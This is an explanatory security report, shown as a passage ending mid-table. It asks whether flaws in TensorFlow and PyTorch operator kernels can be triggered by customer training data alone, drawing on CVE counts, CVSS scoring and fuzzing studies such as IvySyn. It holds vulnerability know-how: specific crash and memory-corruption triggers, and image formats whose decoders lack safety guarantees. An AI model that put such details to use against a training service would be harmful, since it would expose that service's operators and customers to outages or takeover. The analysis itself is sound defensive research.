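# Whether TensorFlow and PyTorch kernel vulnerabilities can be triggered by training data alone

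## What are operator kernels, and what does someone who supplies only data control?

TensorFlow and PyTorch are the two best-known frameworks for building and training neural networks. A programmer describes a model in Python, and the framework does the arithmetic in compiled native code, mostly C++ on ordinary processors and CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, on graphics processors (GPUs). That native code has a long record of security flaws. TensorFlow alone has more than 400 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of reported vulnerabilities, and most of them concern the routines that carry out single steps of a model.

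Many companies train models on data that outsiders supply. For example, a shop might upload product photos to a service and get back an image classifier without sending any code. Whether the service should worry about the CVE record depends on how the shop's photos can affect the native code, which in turn depends on which of that code's inputs the shop controls.

### From a Python call to native code

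A model consists of operators (ops), which are computation steps such as a table lookup or a convolution (sliding a small grid of weights over an image). The arrangement of these operators is the model's computation graph. An operator is only a specification, and the code that performs the computation is called a kernel, which is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. *Create an op*, TensorFlow's guide to adding operators, separates the kernel from the operator's registration, which defines its name, inputs and outputs. One operator can have several kernels, such as one for CPUs and one for GPUs.

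*IvySyn* (Christou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) presents an automated bug-finder for these kernels and describes the layers above them. Model builders call the high-level API, a set of documented Python functions. Those functions call bindings, which translate Python arguments into C++ ones and start the right kernel. Some high-level functions check their arguments first; others add little more than documentation. Any Python program can also call the bindings directly, whether or not the framework's developers intended it, and so skip any checks in the high-level API.

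PyTorch has much the same structure, with a C++ dispatcher that picks the implementation for the available hardware. In *Rise From The Ashes*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trace a family of PyTorch bugs to the boundaries between layers, where the fast native code is written on the assumption that a higher layer has already checked a tensor's shape and type. (A tensor is an array of numbers or strings with any number of dimensions.) Their example is EmbeddingBag, an operator that looks up rows of a table and combines them. Its documented interface allows only certain combinations of dimensions for two of its inputs, but the C++ code did not enforce that rule.

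Developers write kernels in C++ and CUDA for speed, and because each kind of chip needs its own tuned version. These languages are not memory-safe. If a Python program tries to read the eleventh item of a ten-item list, Python raises an error. C++ usually computes the address and reads whatever is there, unless the developer wrote a check. According to *GPU-Fuzz* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026), GPU kernels are especially prone to this because developers write them by hand with intricate pointer arithmetic that bypasses safer abstractions.

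A missing check can affect the process in different ways. An out-of-bounds access is a read or write outside the memory allotted to an array. A read can pull in unrelated data from the same process. A write can overwrite such data, and an attacker who controls both the address and the content of the write may be able to take over the process. The access can also have no visible effect. Li and colleagues found seven memory access violations in PyTorch 2.3.1 and TensorFlow 2.20, and five of them corrupted memory without an error reaching the program.

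In a null-pointer crash, the kernel follows an address that points to nothing, often because an array is empty or missing, and the operating system kills the process. This normally gives the attacker only an outage. A CHECK failure also causes an outage. CHECK is a sanity test in TensorFlow's C++ code, designed to abort the whole process when it fails, including any other work running in it. It does so without corrupting memory. Dividing an integer by zero usually also kills the process.

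TensorFlow's guide for kernel authors describes a less drastic test, OP_REQUIRES, which stops the operator and returns an error. A Python program can catch that error, discard the offending example and continue. The same malformed photo may therefore lead to one rejected upload or end an entire training run, depending on which test the kernel's author used.

### What reaches a kernel

The graph determines whether a kernel runs and where its inputs come from. Attributes are settings, such as the size of a pooling window, that TensorFlow describes as constants fixed when the operator is added to the graph. The kernel receives everything else as input tensors, whose contents can change at every training step.

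The guide recommends using inputs instead of attributes where possible, since inputs are more flexible. As a result, much of an operator's configuration is passed as tensors, such as the target size for a resize or the list of axes to sum over. This report calls these parameter tensors, and calls arrays whose contents come from training examples data tensors. The kernel does not distinguish between the two, and only the pipeline around it determines who fills each one. A kernel that crashes on a negative size, for example, may get that size from a value set by the service's own engineers, which someone who supplies only data cannot change.

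A data tensor has a type (32-bit floating point, for instance), a shape and values, and an outsider may influence one of these without the others. Three terms cover the cases that matter here:

- Model control is the power to choose the graph, the attributes or the parameter tensors.
- Shape control is the power to influence the dimensions of a data tensor.
- Value control is the power to choose the numbers or strings inside a data tensor, but not its dimensions.

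A data-only attacker can submit training examples but no code, model file or operator settings. They always have some value control, sometimes have shape control, and do not have model control. The taxonomy in Vassilev's slides on attacks against machine learning similarly separates control over the training set from control of the model or its source code. This distinction matters because both frameworks treat a model as a program. Under PyTorch's *Security Policy* and its TensorFlow counterpart, running an untrusted model counts as running untrusted code, so a kernel bug gives little extra to an attacker who already has model control.

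Some flaws depend on both the input's shape and the operator's attributes. One of the PyTorch bugs that Li and colleagues report is in a transposed convolution, an operator that enlarges images. The C++ code counts the elements it must process as a 64-bit integer, then converts the count to 32 bits. If the count is too large, it loses its top bits, the GPU launches with the wrong layout, and threads write outside the output buffer. The reported trigger combines an input 40,000 elements long with a stride of 200 in each direction. The length falls under shape control, but the stride is an attribute, and hardly anyone would pick 200. A data-only attacker would therefore have to find a model that already had a similarly large stride, or use a much larger input.

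### One photo in a training job

Suppose a service trains image classifiers with a fixed TensorFlow program. A customer uploads JPEG files, each with a label name such as "boots". The service resizes the photos, groups them into batches and trains a convolutional network on them. The table shows how one photo is processed at each step, using TensorFlow's default sizes.

| Step | What the customer chose | What the service chose |
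|---|---|---|
| Decode | The bytes of the file, and through them the height and width | Number of colour channels, downscaling ratio, whether to accept truncated files |
| Resize | Pixel values, incoming height and width | Target size (256 × 256), interpolation method |
| Batch | Pixel values, how many photos there are | Batch size (32), whether to shuffle |
| Label | The label's name | The list of classes, the rule that turns names into integers |
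| Convolution | Pixel values | Filter size, strides, padding, dilations, data layout, number type |
| Loss | Which of the permitted classes the photo belongs to | The loss function, the number of classes |
| Gradient | Nothing further | Every operator and setting |

A customer's control over shape is mostly in the first two rows. They can send a photo one pixel high or ten thousand wide, and the decoder and the resize kernel must handle it. In TensorFlow's *tf.io.decode_jpeg*, the `channels` attribute can force three colour channels, but its default of 0 uses the number in the file. The decoder is also suspect for reasons other than shape, because it parses a complicated format in native code and JPEG is not on the list of formats that TensorFlow's maintainers consider safe for untrusted input.

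After the resize, the customer loses nearly all of that freedom. TensorFlow's *tf.keras.utils.image_dataset_from_directory*, which can load, resize and batch the images in one call, takes the image size and batch size from the service's code. Every full batch then measures 32 × 256 × 256 × 3, whatever the customer sent. The number of photos can still affect the size of the last batch. With 33 photos, that batch holds a single image, unless the service drops incomplete batches.

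At the convolution, the customer has value control only. With the usual data layout, the calculation in TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.Conv2D* comes to this, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the strides and the sum runs over *di*, *dj* and *q*:

output[b, i, j, k] = Σ input[b, s₁·i + di, s₂·j + dj, q] × filter[di, dj, q, k]

The brackets hold everything that decides which memory the kernel touches, and no pixel value appears inside them. A pixel is only ever a factor in a multiplication. Making it black, white or garbage changes the result and leaves the addresses alone. The size of the output does not depend on pixels either. Li and colleagues give the height as

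H_out = (H_in + 2P − D(K − 1) − 1) / S + 1

with the division rounded down, where P is the padding, D the dilation, K the filter size and S the stride. The one term an outsider could ever influence is the input height, H_in, and the resize has already set that to 256.

The filter reaches the kernel as an input tensor. Training on the customer's photos adjusts the filter's values but never changes its dimensions.

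Unlike a pixel value, an integer label is an index that selects one of the model's outputs. With ten classes, the valid labels are 0 to 9. According to TensorFlow's documentation of a standard loss operator for integer labels, any other value raises an exception on a CPU and yields NaN ("not a number") results on a GPU. In this job, the customer supplies a name and the service converts it to an integer, so an invalid index should not arise. It could if the service builds its class list from whatever folder names it finds while the model still has exactly ten outputs, because an eleventh name would become label 10.

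The last step runs operators that the model's author may never have called explicitly. To compute gradients, the framework adds a backward operator for each forward one, and the backward operators have their own kernels and flaws. According to Arch Linux's *CVE-2021-29522 log*, the gradient operators for three-dimensional convolution fail to check for empty inputs, so an attacker who controls the input sizes can make them divide by zero. The photo job uses two-dimensional convolution, and the resize step already fixed its input sizes.

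### The gap between a reproducer and a customer

Public advisories usually demonstrate a kernel flaw with a reproducer, a short program that calls one operator directly. GitHub's *Division by 0 in `Conv2D`* (2021) is typical. The program creates an empty image and an empty filter, whose dimensions are all zero, and passes them to the raw convolution operator. The kernel checks whether the image's depth is a multiple of the filter's depth, which divides by zero and crashes the process.

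The "attacker" to whom GitHub attributes the crash is whoever writes the Python call. Our photo customer can't choose the filter shape. Triggering this flaw requires control of the model, because someone would have to build a useless model with a zero-depth filter.

According to TensorFlow's *Module* page for raw operators, only library writers are likely to need them. Reproducers that call them also tend to run in eager mode, TensorFlow's default, which executes each operator as soon as Python reaches it. TensorFlow's maintainers note that eager mode skips shape-inference functions and any checks inside them. Some arguments that crash a kernel in a reproducer might therefore fail harmlessly before reaching the kernel in a model that runs as a graph.

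Some reproducers that make a raw call may still reveal a bug that data alone can trigger. A year later, the same operator had another division by zero, described in GitHub's *TensorFlow vulnerable to floating point exception in `Conv2D`* (2022). The program there looks much like the first, but this time the filter is a valid 1 × 1 grid and the image has a height of zero. The call adds one row of padding above and one below, so the height formula gives an output of two rows, built entirely from padding. The bad argument is the shape of the data tensor, so shape control might be enough, provided the service's own model pads in this way and nothing upstream rejects or resizes an empty image. In the photo job, the resize rules it out.

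Using CVSS, the standard severity score, GitHub rated the 2022 flaw as exploitable over a network and the 2021 flaw as requiring local access. These ratings happen to match the difference between the two flaws, but a score for an operator can't reflect a resize step in a particular company's pipeline.

A flaw is reachable if an input the attacker controls can trigger it in the deployed pipeline. It is exploitable if triggering it also gives the attacker something useful, from a crash to the ability to run code. TensorFlow's maintainers accept memory corruption in an operator as a security issue only when an attacker could reach and exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. Bug-finding research tends to show much less than this. Christou and colleagues, for example, show that a call to a Python function can cause a crash, but do not address how an attacker would use that crash in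 a particular application.

The second test can fail even when the first succeeds. If each customer's job runs in its own process, a photo that triggers a CHECK failure crashes only the job of the customer who sent it. If the service trains one model on many customers' photos in a single process, the same photo stops training for all of them, and could do so again at every restart until someone removes it. An out-of-bounds read is even harder to exploit. The bytes it reads might end up as a few wrong numbers in one training step, and a customer who wanted to see them would have to recover them from the finished model.

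## Why does TensorFlow have hundreds of kernel CVEs and PyTorch far fewer?

The gap comes largely from how people reported crashes. In 2021 and 2022, TensorFlow's maintainers routinely published an advisory with a CVE number when an operator read stray memory or killed the process, even if they had found the bug themselves. PyTorch has no comparable series of advisories. Most of its operator CVEs date from 2025, and at least one followed a submission to an independent vulnerability database rather than an advisory from the project. The totals are therefore a poor guide to which framework has safer kernels.

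### Who assigns the numbers

The CVE programme lets several hundred organisations, including GitHub, assign CVE numbers. A project's maintainers can request one while drafting an advisory on GitHub. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) then republishes the record and may add its own severity score. For example, NVD's *CVE-2023-25664* (2023), a TensorFlow record, lists GitHub as its source.

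An organisation that assigns CVE numbers doesn't need the maintainers' consent or proof that an attacker could reach the flaw in a working product. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, published *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024) about saved models that can contain arbitrary Python code. Google said this was not a vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation already covered the risk. CERT/CC published a CVE anyway, to persuade users to upgrade.

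In 2021, TensorFlow's maintainers assigned CVE numbers to bugs that many projects would have fixed without one. That year's advisories include crashes that users had posted as public GitHub issues, and others with the note "discovered internally".

### Reconciling the totals

Debian, a Linux distribution that tracks flaws in the software it packages, lists 429 TensorFlow CVEs, while the alert service stack.watch counts 432. The difference matches three records missing from Debian's list: one for TensorFlow's Java library, one for its model server and one for random output from a compiled model. About four in five TensorFlow CVEs concern the core modules, which include the operators and their kernels.

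The table gives both counts, along with Debian's list for PyTorch as of early December 2026. Debian's columns group CVEs by the year in the CVE number, while stack.watch groups them by publication date.

| Year | TensorFlow, Debian | TensorFlow, stack.watch | PyTorch, Debian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | – | 0 |
| 2019 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 2020 | 34 | 35 | 0 |
| 2021 | 201 | 201 | 0 |
| 2022 | 164 | 164 | 0 |
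| 2023 | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 2 | 25 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 (to April) | 11 |

Other totals are counted differently. *tensorflow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, an aggregator's page, has 403 records because it counts only those that name the vendor as "tensorflow". It omits records that name Google instead and includes some for Keras, a high-level library often used with TensorFlow. ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for tensorflow in pypi* lists advisories, and one advisory often covers three packages (the standard, CPU-only and GPU versions), so counting affected packages would count the same bug three times.

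Old flaws can also receive new identifiers. *PYSEC-2026-936*, in the open-source vulnerability database OSV, describes a TensorFlow Lite bug that already had a CVE from 2022. *PYSEC-2026-3249*, also in OSV, has the same title and score as a CVE from February 2022. Counting these identifiers by year would wrongly suggest that discoveries of new flaws picked up again in 2026.

The PyTorch column is also incomplete, since it omits a 2022 code-execution flaw that stack.watch includes. But stack.watch has only 16 PyTorch records for 2025, while Debian has 25. DepScope, a site that tracks bugs in software packages, lists 43 "known bugs" for PyTorch, but several flaws appear twice under different identifiers. TensorFlow has about 11 times as many records as PyTorch on Debian's lists and about 20 times as many on stack.watch.

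TensorFlow's 2021 peak in CVEs came from a few bulk publications. All but one of Debian's 201 records from that year fall into three unbroken runs of CVE numbers, with 108, 58 and 34 entries. The first run matches the length of TensorFlow's own advisory series, which had reached number 108 at that point. The maintainers generally saved fixes for a quarterly release and published the advisories together.

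### TensorFlow's older and current rules

An older version of TensorFlow's security policy defined vulnerabilities broadly. As a general rule, any bug that made TensorFlow access memory it did not own or "terminate in an unclean way" counted as one. Intended behaviour was exempt, such as a file-writing operator writing files, or an operator stopping with an ordinary error because it needed more memory than the machine had.

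That definition applied whether or not a sensible model would ever pass the bad arguments. A CHECK failure is an unclean exit, so a three-line reproducer could be enough for a CVE. The maintainers asked reporters to describe who could exploit the bug and what they would gain, and they already warned users to treat models as programs, but neither the request nor the warning limited the definition.

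TensorFlow's current policy does limit which bugs count as vulnerabilities. Memory corruption in an operator must be reachable and exploitable through a benign, production-grade model, and the maintainers now ask reporters to demonstrate an exploit against a model that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has published on TensorFlow Hub, an online model collection. They also exclude outages in which one model brings down a shared server, reasoning that models can exhaust resources in many ways and that monitors can restart the server.

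A service that accepts only customer data is similarly concerned with whether an outsider can reach the bug through the service's own harmless model. But requiring an exploit is stricter than such a service would want. Its model might use an operator that none of Alphabet's published models contains, and a crash that stops everyone's training could matter even if nobody can turn it into code execution.

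The policy also covers the files that data arrives in. Based on the security history of the libraries involved, TensorFlow's maintainers consider these formats safe for untrusted input:

- PNG, BMP and GIF images
- WAV audio
- RAW and RAW_PADDED, which are plain bytes that TensorFlow reads directly as numbers
- CSV tables
- PROTO, Google's Protocol Buffers format for structured records

They tell users to sandbox the processing of everything else, including anything that goes through the add-on library tensorflow-io. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the damage if an attacker takes over the process.

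JPEG and video are not on the list, and the maintainers do not treat bugs in parsing unlisted formats as vulnerabilities. This exclusion matters more to the photo service than the one for hostile models. If a customer's JPEG corrupted memory in the decoder, an attacker would have succeeded with data alone, but the maintainers might not issue a CVE. So a lack of recent CVEs for JPEG decoding is weak evidence that it is safe.

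The aggregator with 403 records includes CVE-2022-23584, a 2022 flaw with a severity score of 7.6 out of 10. It occurs in TensorFlow's PNG decoder, which uses memory after releasing it.

### Did the new rule cause the fall?

TensorFlow's rewritten policy was in place by April 16, 2024, when CERT/CC quoted from it in the Keras notice. The yearly CVE count had fallen before that date, from 164 in 2022 to 22 in 2023, but TensorFlow may have rewritten the policy earlier, possibly during 2023.

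TensorFlow's last batch of 2022 had 25 records, and the next, in March 2023, had 21. The main change came afterwards, when the batches stopped. Debian's list has only one later record, for a crash that the developers fixed in version 2.13.

The March 2023 batch still seems to follow the older rule. For example, it includes a crash that occurs when someone sets a printing operator to print zero items, which a customer's training data cannot do. If the maintainers adopted the stricter rule soon afterwards, that could explain why no further batches followed, but not why the batches had already shrunk since 2021.

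Other causes are also plausible. Four of the last five advisories on TensorFlow's 2023 list credit members of a single group, Qihoo 360's AIVul Team, so a few people moving to other work could have had a large effect. Reporters may also have already found the easy bugs. The dates don't show which of these causes mattered.

### How PyTorch crashes became CVEs

PyTorch's policy is less specific about operators. As of version 2.6.0, PyTorch's maintainers state that none of the topics under "Using Pytorch Securely" count as vulnerabilities, including untrusted models, distributed training and "untrusted inputs during training and prediction". Read literally, this would exclude every attack through training data. But the maintainers also promise to investigate all legitimate reports, so they may only mean that the general risks they describe there are not bugs.

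PyTorch's advice on untrusted inputs is to give the model few permissions, install security updates, and validate and filter the data. Most of the examples concern text, such as removing script fragments or testing for prompt injection (instructions hidden in a language model's input). They don't mention checking tensor dimensions or index ranges, which would matter more for a kernel. PyTorch has no counterpart to TensorFlow's list of safe formats or its test for memory corruption in operators.

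Outsiders can obtain CVEs regardless of the policy. CVE-2025-2953 concerns `torch.mkldnn_max_pool2d`, a version of max pooling (keeping the largest value in each window of an image) that uses an Intel library. Chainguard's *CGA-42h9-pcw6-77f2* (2025) cites a public PyTorch GitHub issue and a submission to VulDB, a vulnerability database that can assign CVE numbers. An outsider could therefore turn an ordinary bug report into a CVE without using PyTorch's private reporting channel.

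According to OSV's *PYSEC-2025-191* (2025), an attacker with local access can use the flaw to cause denial of service, but the vulnerability's "real existence" is still in doubt. The record also cites PyTorch's warning about unknown models. The doubt is probably about whether the crash is a security issue rather than whether it happens, because another record in DepScope's list gives 2.7.1-rc1 as the fixed version.

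Several other PyTorch records from early 2025 follow the same pattern. They describe memory corruption or crashes in functions such as `lstm_cell`, `ctc_loss` and `pad_packed_sequence`. Nearly all specify a local attack, because the scorer assumed that the attacker makes the Python call. That label does not rule out a trigger in training data, since real models use these functions to process sequences of text, speech or other data.

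Some PyTorch records from September 2025 barely describe a security problem. One describes "unexpected behavior" when `torch.rot90`, which rotates an array, is used with `torch.randn_like`, which fills one with random numbers. Another describes a distance calculation that gives incorrect results. Both have a severity score of 5.3. PyTorch's total includes both possible memory corruption and ordinary wrong answers, so its jump in 2025 doesn't necessarily mean the kernels became less safe.

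### Operator CVEs in 2026

Neither Debian list has a 2026 record for an operator kernel. PyTorch's eleven entries from that year concern either the loading of saved models and other files or TorchServe, a server for running trained models. Exploiting the loading flaws generally requires the service to open a malicious model or program file, which an attacker who controls only the training data cannot supply.

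TensorFlow has a CVE from February 2026, although stack.watch's count for that year is zero. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-2492* (2026) describes a flaw in how TensorFlow loads plugins for HDF5, a file format for large arrays. To exploit it, an attacker must already be able to run code on the machine. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, assigned the CVE number.

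According to CraftedSignal, another 2026 flaw lets a malicious GIF make torchvision, PyTorch's companion image library, read outside its memory, which may cause a crash or disclose nearby data. The flaw is in a file decoder rather than a model's operators, but the photo customer could still trigger it by uploading a GIF to a service that decodes images with an affected version.

Researchers are still finding operator bugs despite the lack of operator CVEs. Some of the seven memory access violations reported by Li and colleagues are in TensorFlow 2.20, a version much newer than the last bulk advisories. AI systems could find many more. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that OpenAI's agents built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel at about $1,280 per flaw. A similar search of TensorFlow or PyTorch could produce hundreds of reproducers,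 and the number of new CVEs would depend heavily on whether the assigners asked for a realistic attack.

### Why a library flaw can score 9.8

CVSS scores combine how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much damage it does. For flaws whose damage stays within the vulnerable component, version 3.1 of the standard uses these formulas:

Exploitability = 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × user interaction

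Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss and 0 for none. If there is any impact, the score is the sum of the two results, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Access is 0.85 for an attack over a network and 0.55 for a local one. The value for privileges is 0.85 if the attacker needs none and 0.62 if the attacker needs low privileges.

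The same bug can therefore get very different scores, depending on how the scorer imagines the attack. The table uses the values for an easy attack (0.77 for complexity) that needs no action from anyone else (0.85 for user interaction).

| Assumed attacker | Crash only | High loss of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Local, low privileges | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Network, low privileges | 6.5 | 8.8 |
| Network, no privileges | 7.5 | 9.8 |

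TensorFlow bugs that can all kill the process have different severity scores. A division by zero from November 2021 has a score of 5.5, and several CHECK failures from February 2022 have 6.5. A crash from March 2023 has 7.5, even though it is triggered by a non-positive pooling window or stride, values that the model's author sets.

The average score on stack.watch rose from 6.62 for 2021 to 7.78 for 2023, though changes in scorers' assumptions could account for part of that rise. RadicalNotion.AI's *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* also counts 432 records but gives an average of 6.0, while stack.watch's yearly figures work out to about 6.9. According to RadicalNotion.AI, 260 of the records have a public exploit, but none is in the US government's catalogue of flaws known to have been used in attacks. Since TensorFlow's advisories usually include a reproducer, many of those exploits may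 only be direct calls that crash an operator.

CVE-2023-25668 has the highest score in the table. Tenable's *CVE-2023-25668* (2023) rates it 9.8 because the attack is easy to carry out over a network, needs no privileges and could lead to code execution. Matching advisory text in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53619* (2026) describes a much narrower trigger. The flaw affects a family of operators that simulate the effect of storing numbers with fewer bits. Their `axis` attribute selects a dimension of the input, and if it exceeds the number of dimensions, the code reads outside the list of dimensions.

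In an ordinary image model, the service sets `axis`, and a photo batch has four dimensions whatever the customer uploads, so an attacker would normally need control of the model to trigger the flaw. Under CVSS guidance, scorers should assume a reasonable worst-case use of a library, because they can't know every program that will include it. This helps explain the 9.8 rating, but it also means the rating doesn't estimate the risk to a particular training service.

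Scores can also differ because scorers disagree about the damage a flaw could do, even when they agree about access. CVE-2023-25664 is a heap buffer overflow, a write past the end of an array's memory, in the gradient of average pooling. It has a score of 9.8 on stack.watch, which fits a flaw that could let an attacker take over the process. OSV's *CVE-2023-25664* (2023) gives it 7.5, with a high loss of availability but no loss of confidentiality or integrity, which fits a flaw that only crashes the process.

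A record's wording can also conflict with its severity scores. OSV's *GHSA-rrmf-rvhw-rf47* (2025) repeats a description of a PyTorch flaw as "critical", but scores it 5.3 under CVSS version 3.1 and 1.9 under version 4. The affected function, `torch.jit.script`, compiles a model's Python code, so an attacker would normally need to supply code to control its input.

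## What do fuzzing studies show about the inputs that trigger kernel bugs?

Fuzzing studies are more useful here than CVE records, which often don't make clear who would control the argument that causes a crash. A fuzzer runs a program on large numbers of odd inputs and logs the ones that break it, so the results can be sorted by what was wrong with the input. In the most detailed dataset of this kind, at most a third of the crashes came from the contents of a tensor rather than its shape or an operator's settings. Of the 27 serious memory errors, at most 4 came from tensor contents.

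The fuzzers also changed arguments that a customer never sets, so those figures don't show how many of the bugs a customer's training data could trigger.

### How operator fuzzers work

A convolution operator requires tensors with a certain number type and number of dimensions, and its first few checks reject almost everything else, so random bytes are a poor way to test it. A good fuzzer has to produce inputs that pass those checks but are unusual enough to break the code that runs after them.

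*DocTer* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2021) extracted 16,035 rules for valid inputs from the documentation of TensorFlow, PyTorch and MXNet (another framework), covering 2,415 functions with a precision of about 85%. It then generated inputs that obeyed the rules, inputs that broke them, and boundary cases such as zero or the largest possible integer. It found 94 bugs, while a version without the rules found 59. Of the 94, 63 were new, and one of those received a CVE.

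The main example is a division by zero in TensorFlow's three-dimensional max pooling, which occurs when the pooling window has a size of zero. The padding argument must also be one of two permitted words, or an earlier check rejects the call. Random inputs would almost never meet both conditions. An attacker who controls only the training data can't set either value, because both are attributes.

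Fuzzing can't show whether training data alone can trigger a kernel bug. When a fuzzer tests a convolution, it may vary the filter and strides as freely as the image, but it never runs the pipeline that determines which of these inputs an outsider controls.

Some fuzzers test whole models instead of single operators. *May the Feedback Be with You!* (2025) describes these model-level fuzzers as generating a model definition and input tensors that fit it. They therefore control the model as well as its inputs, unlike an attacker who can supply only training data, even though testing whole models may seem closer to what a training service does.

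### What triggered IvySyn's crashes

The most useful dataset for this question is from IvySyn, a fuzzer that Christou and colleagues built. It covers older versions, TensorFlow 2.6 and PyTorch 1.11, but it records which kind of change led to each reproducer.

IvySyn changes arguments at the kernel, below the Python layers. C++ code declares the type of every argument, so IvySyn can determine where a tensor or an integer belongs without documentation or hand-written rules. It wraps each kernel in extra code and runs the framework's own unit tests. When a test reaches a wrapped kernel, the wrapper calls the kernel repeatedly with altered versions of the test's arguments.

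For tensors, the alterations include empty arrays, arrays with random dimensions, arrays with up to 15 dimensions, and arrays filled with a very large positive or negative number. IvySyn makes similar changes to lists and single numbers. It also permutes the test's original arguments, so a tensor may end up in a position meant for another. Christou and colleagues chose these alterations after studying about 240 TensorFlow CVEs and a set of PyTorch bug reports, so IvySyn mostly searched for kinds of bugs that people had already found.

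If the process dies, IvySyn logs the arguments and tries to generate a short Python program that reproduces the crash. It fuzzed 1,159 kernels (412 in TensorFlow and 747 in PyTorch) and crashed 184. The generated programs reproduced the crash for 135 of these, and most of the other 49 were PyTorch kernels that Python programs can't call directly. The frameworks' developers fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities as a result, and 39 received CVEs.

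The table groups the reproducers by what IvySyn changed. A segfault occurs when the operating system stops a process for accessing memory it isn't allowed to use. The aborts are TensorFlow's CHECK failures. Arithmetic errors are mostly divisions by zero.

| What IvySyn changed | Reproducers | Segfaults | Aborts | Arithmetic errors | CVEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor shape | 57 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 24 |
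| Tensor values (extreme) | 25 | 2 | 22 | 1 | 8 |
| Order of the original arguments | 19 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 7 |
| Arguments that aren't tensors | 34 | 22 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 135 | 59 | 56 | 20 | 39 |

The shape row combines 46 reproducers with random dimensions, eight with empty tensors and three with very deep ones. For extreme values, Christou and colleagues report 22 arithmetic errors and two aborts in their text, but 22 aborts and one arithmetic error in their table. The figures here follow the table because its columns add up.

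Shapes are the largest group of triggers, but many of these tensors would never hold customer data. One of the CVEs is for a TensorFlow operator that deletes a stored tensor. The operator aborts the process if its `handle` input, which identifies the tensor, has the wrong number of dimensions. A customer can't change that handle by uploading oddly shaped photos.

### How many crashes could values alone have caused?

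The 25 extreme-value reproducers and the 19 permutations add up to 44 out of 135, or about 33%. This is a generous upper bound on the share of this sample that someone could trigger by choosing tensor contents, because it includes every permutation, and swapping two tensors can change a shape as well as the values.

The upper bound is also generous because it includes parameter tensors. For example, TensorFlow's padding operator takes the padding amounts as a tensor, and it once crashed when a user asked for very large amounts. In fuzzing, this would count as an extreme tensor value. Some crashes do depend on numbers that could plausibly come from data, such as the one IvySyn found in EditDistance, an operator that compares sequences.

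In TensorFlow, 43 of the 86 reproducers came from extreme values or permutations. In PyTorch, only one of 49 did, and it was a permutation. PyTorch usually passes settings to its kernels as plain numbers and lists, which IvySyn counted separately and which account for 34 of the PyTorch reproducers. Many of TensorFlow's "value" crashes may therefore come from bad settings passed as tensors.

But the frameworks also handle errors differently. Of the 44 reproducers under the ceiling, 39 caused aborts, and IvySyn found no aborts in PyTorch. A bad value that ends a TensorFlow process might only cause an ordinary Python exception in PyTorch. The totals aren't enough to separate these two explanations.

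The ceiling is much lower for memory safety, since only four of the 59 segfaults came from extreme values or permutations. Christou and colleagues reran the segfaults under AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects and identifies memory-access errors. It can't analyse GPU code, where four of the PyTorch segfaults occurred, so the team classified the other 55.

| AddressSanitizer result | TensorFlow | PyTorch |
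|---|---|---|
| Null-pointer crash | 18 | 10 |
| Read at an address the caller could control | 6 | 12 |
| Other read of heap memory | 0 | 4 |
| Write at an address the caller could control | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds write to heap memory | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 26 | 29 |

Of the 55 segfaults, 27 were more serious than a null-pointer crash, and five of those involved memory writes. Christou and colleagues don't report which of IvySyn's changes caused each of the 27, but only three TensorFlow segfaults and one PyTorch segfault came from values or permutations, so those changes can explain at most four of them.

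"Control" here means control by whoever calls the kernel. In PyTorch's `_remove_batch_dim`, the kernel wrote one integer to a position determined by another, `out_dim`, without checking either. Christou and colleagues describe both integers as attacker-provided and explain how an attacker could use the write to tamper with the process. In a training service, though, `out_dim` would come from the program, not from a customer's file.

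### Why the true share could be higher or lower

IvySyn changes only the inputs that a kernel receives when it runs, so it did not fuzz TensorFlow's attributes and could not find bugs like the zero-sized pooling window in DocTer's example. Including such bugs would have added crashes that require control of the model, which would have lowered the share of crashes that training data alone might trigger.

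IvySyn would also have missed bugs that data can trigger because it filled each tensor it generated with copies of a single value. For instance, it would not have generated a list of row numbers with one bad entry among many good ones, or a list in the wrong order. Real training data can easily contain either.

A comparison with DocTer suggests that these gaps limit what IvySyn finds. Christou and colleagues ran both tools ten times on a shared set of 230 kernels. IvySyn produced 19 reproducers that DocTer missed, and DocTer produced 11 that IvySyn missed. Christou and colleagues attribute IvySyn's misses mainly to the unfuzzed attributes and the single-value tensors, but don't report how many each accounted for.

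IvySyn also detected a bug only if the process crashed, so it would have missed out-of-bounds reads with no visible effect. This matters more for tensor values than for most other inputs, because a customer might send an index that is only slightly out of range.

IvySyn counted at most one crash per kernel, so a kernel that fails on both an empty tensor and a bad index appears once, under whichever change crashed it first. The 33% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these reproducers that values alone could trigger, but it doesn't limit how many of the 1,159 kernels have such a bug.

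### A similar count from older flaws

In *History-Driven Fuzzing For Deep Learning Libraries*, Shiri Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues started from known flaws instead of new crashes. They examined 376 records: 278 from TensorFlow's security advisories and 98 from PyTorch's GitHub issues, because PyTorch had only four CVEs at the time. They identified 33 root causes and turned them into rules that their fuzzer, Orion, used to generate bad inputs. They also report how many of the old flaws fit each rule, so the flaws can be grouped in much the same way as IvySyn's reproducers.

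| What triggers the flaw | IvySyn, TensorFlow | Orion's records, TensorFlow | IvySyn, PyTorch | Orion's records, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor shape | 43 (50%) | 104 (37%) | 14 (29%) | 23 (23%) |
| Extreme tensor values | 25 (29%) | 70 (25%) | 0 | 37 (38%) |
| Permuted arguments | 18 (21%) | – | 1 (2%) | – |
| Arguments that aren't tensors | 0 | 96 (35%) | 34 (69%) | 32 (33%) |
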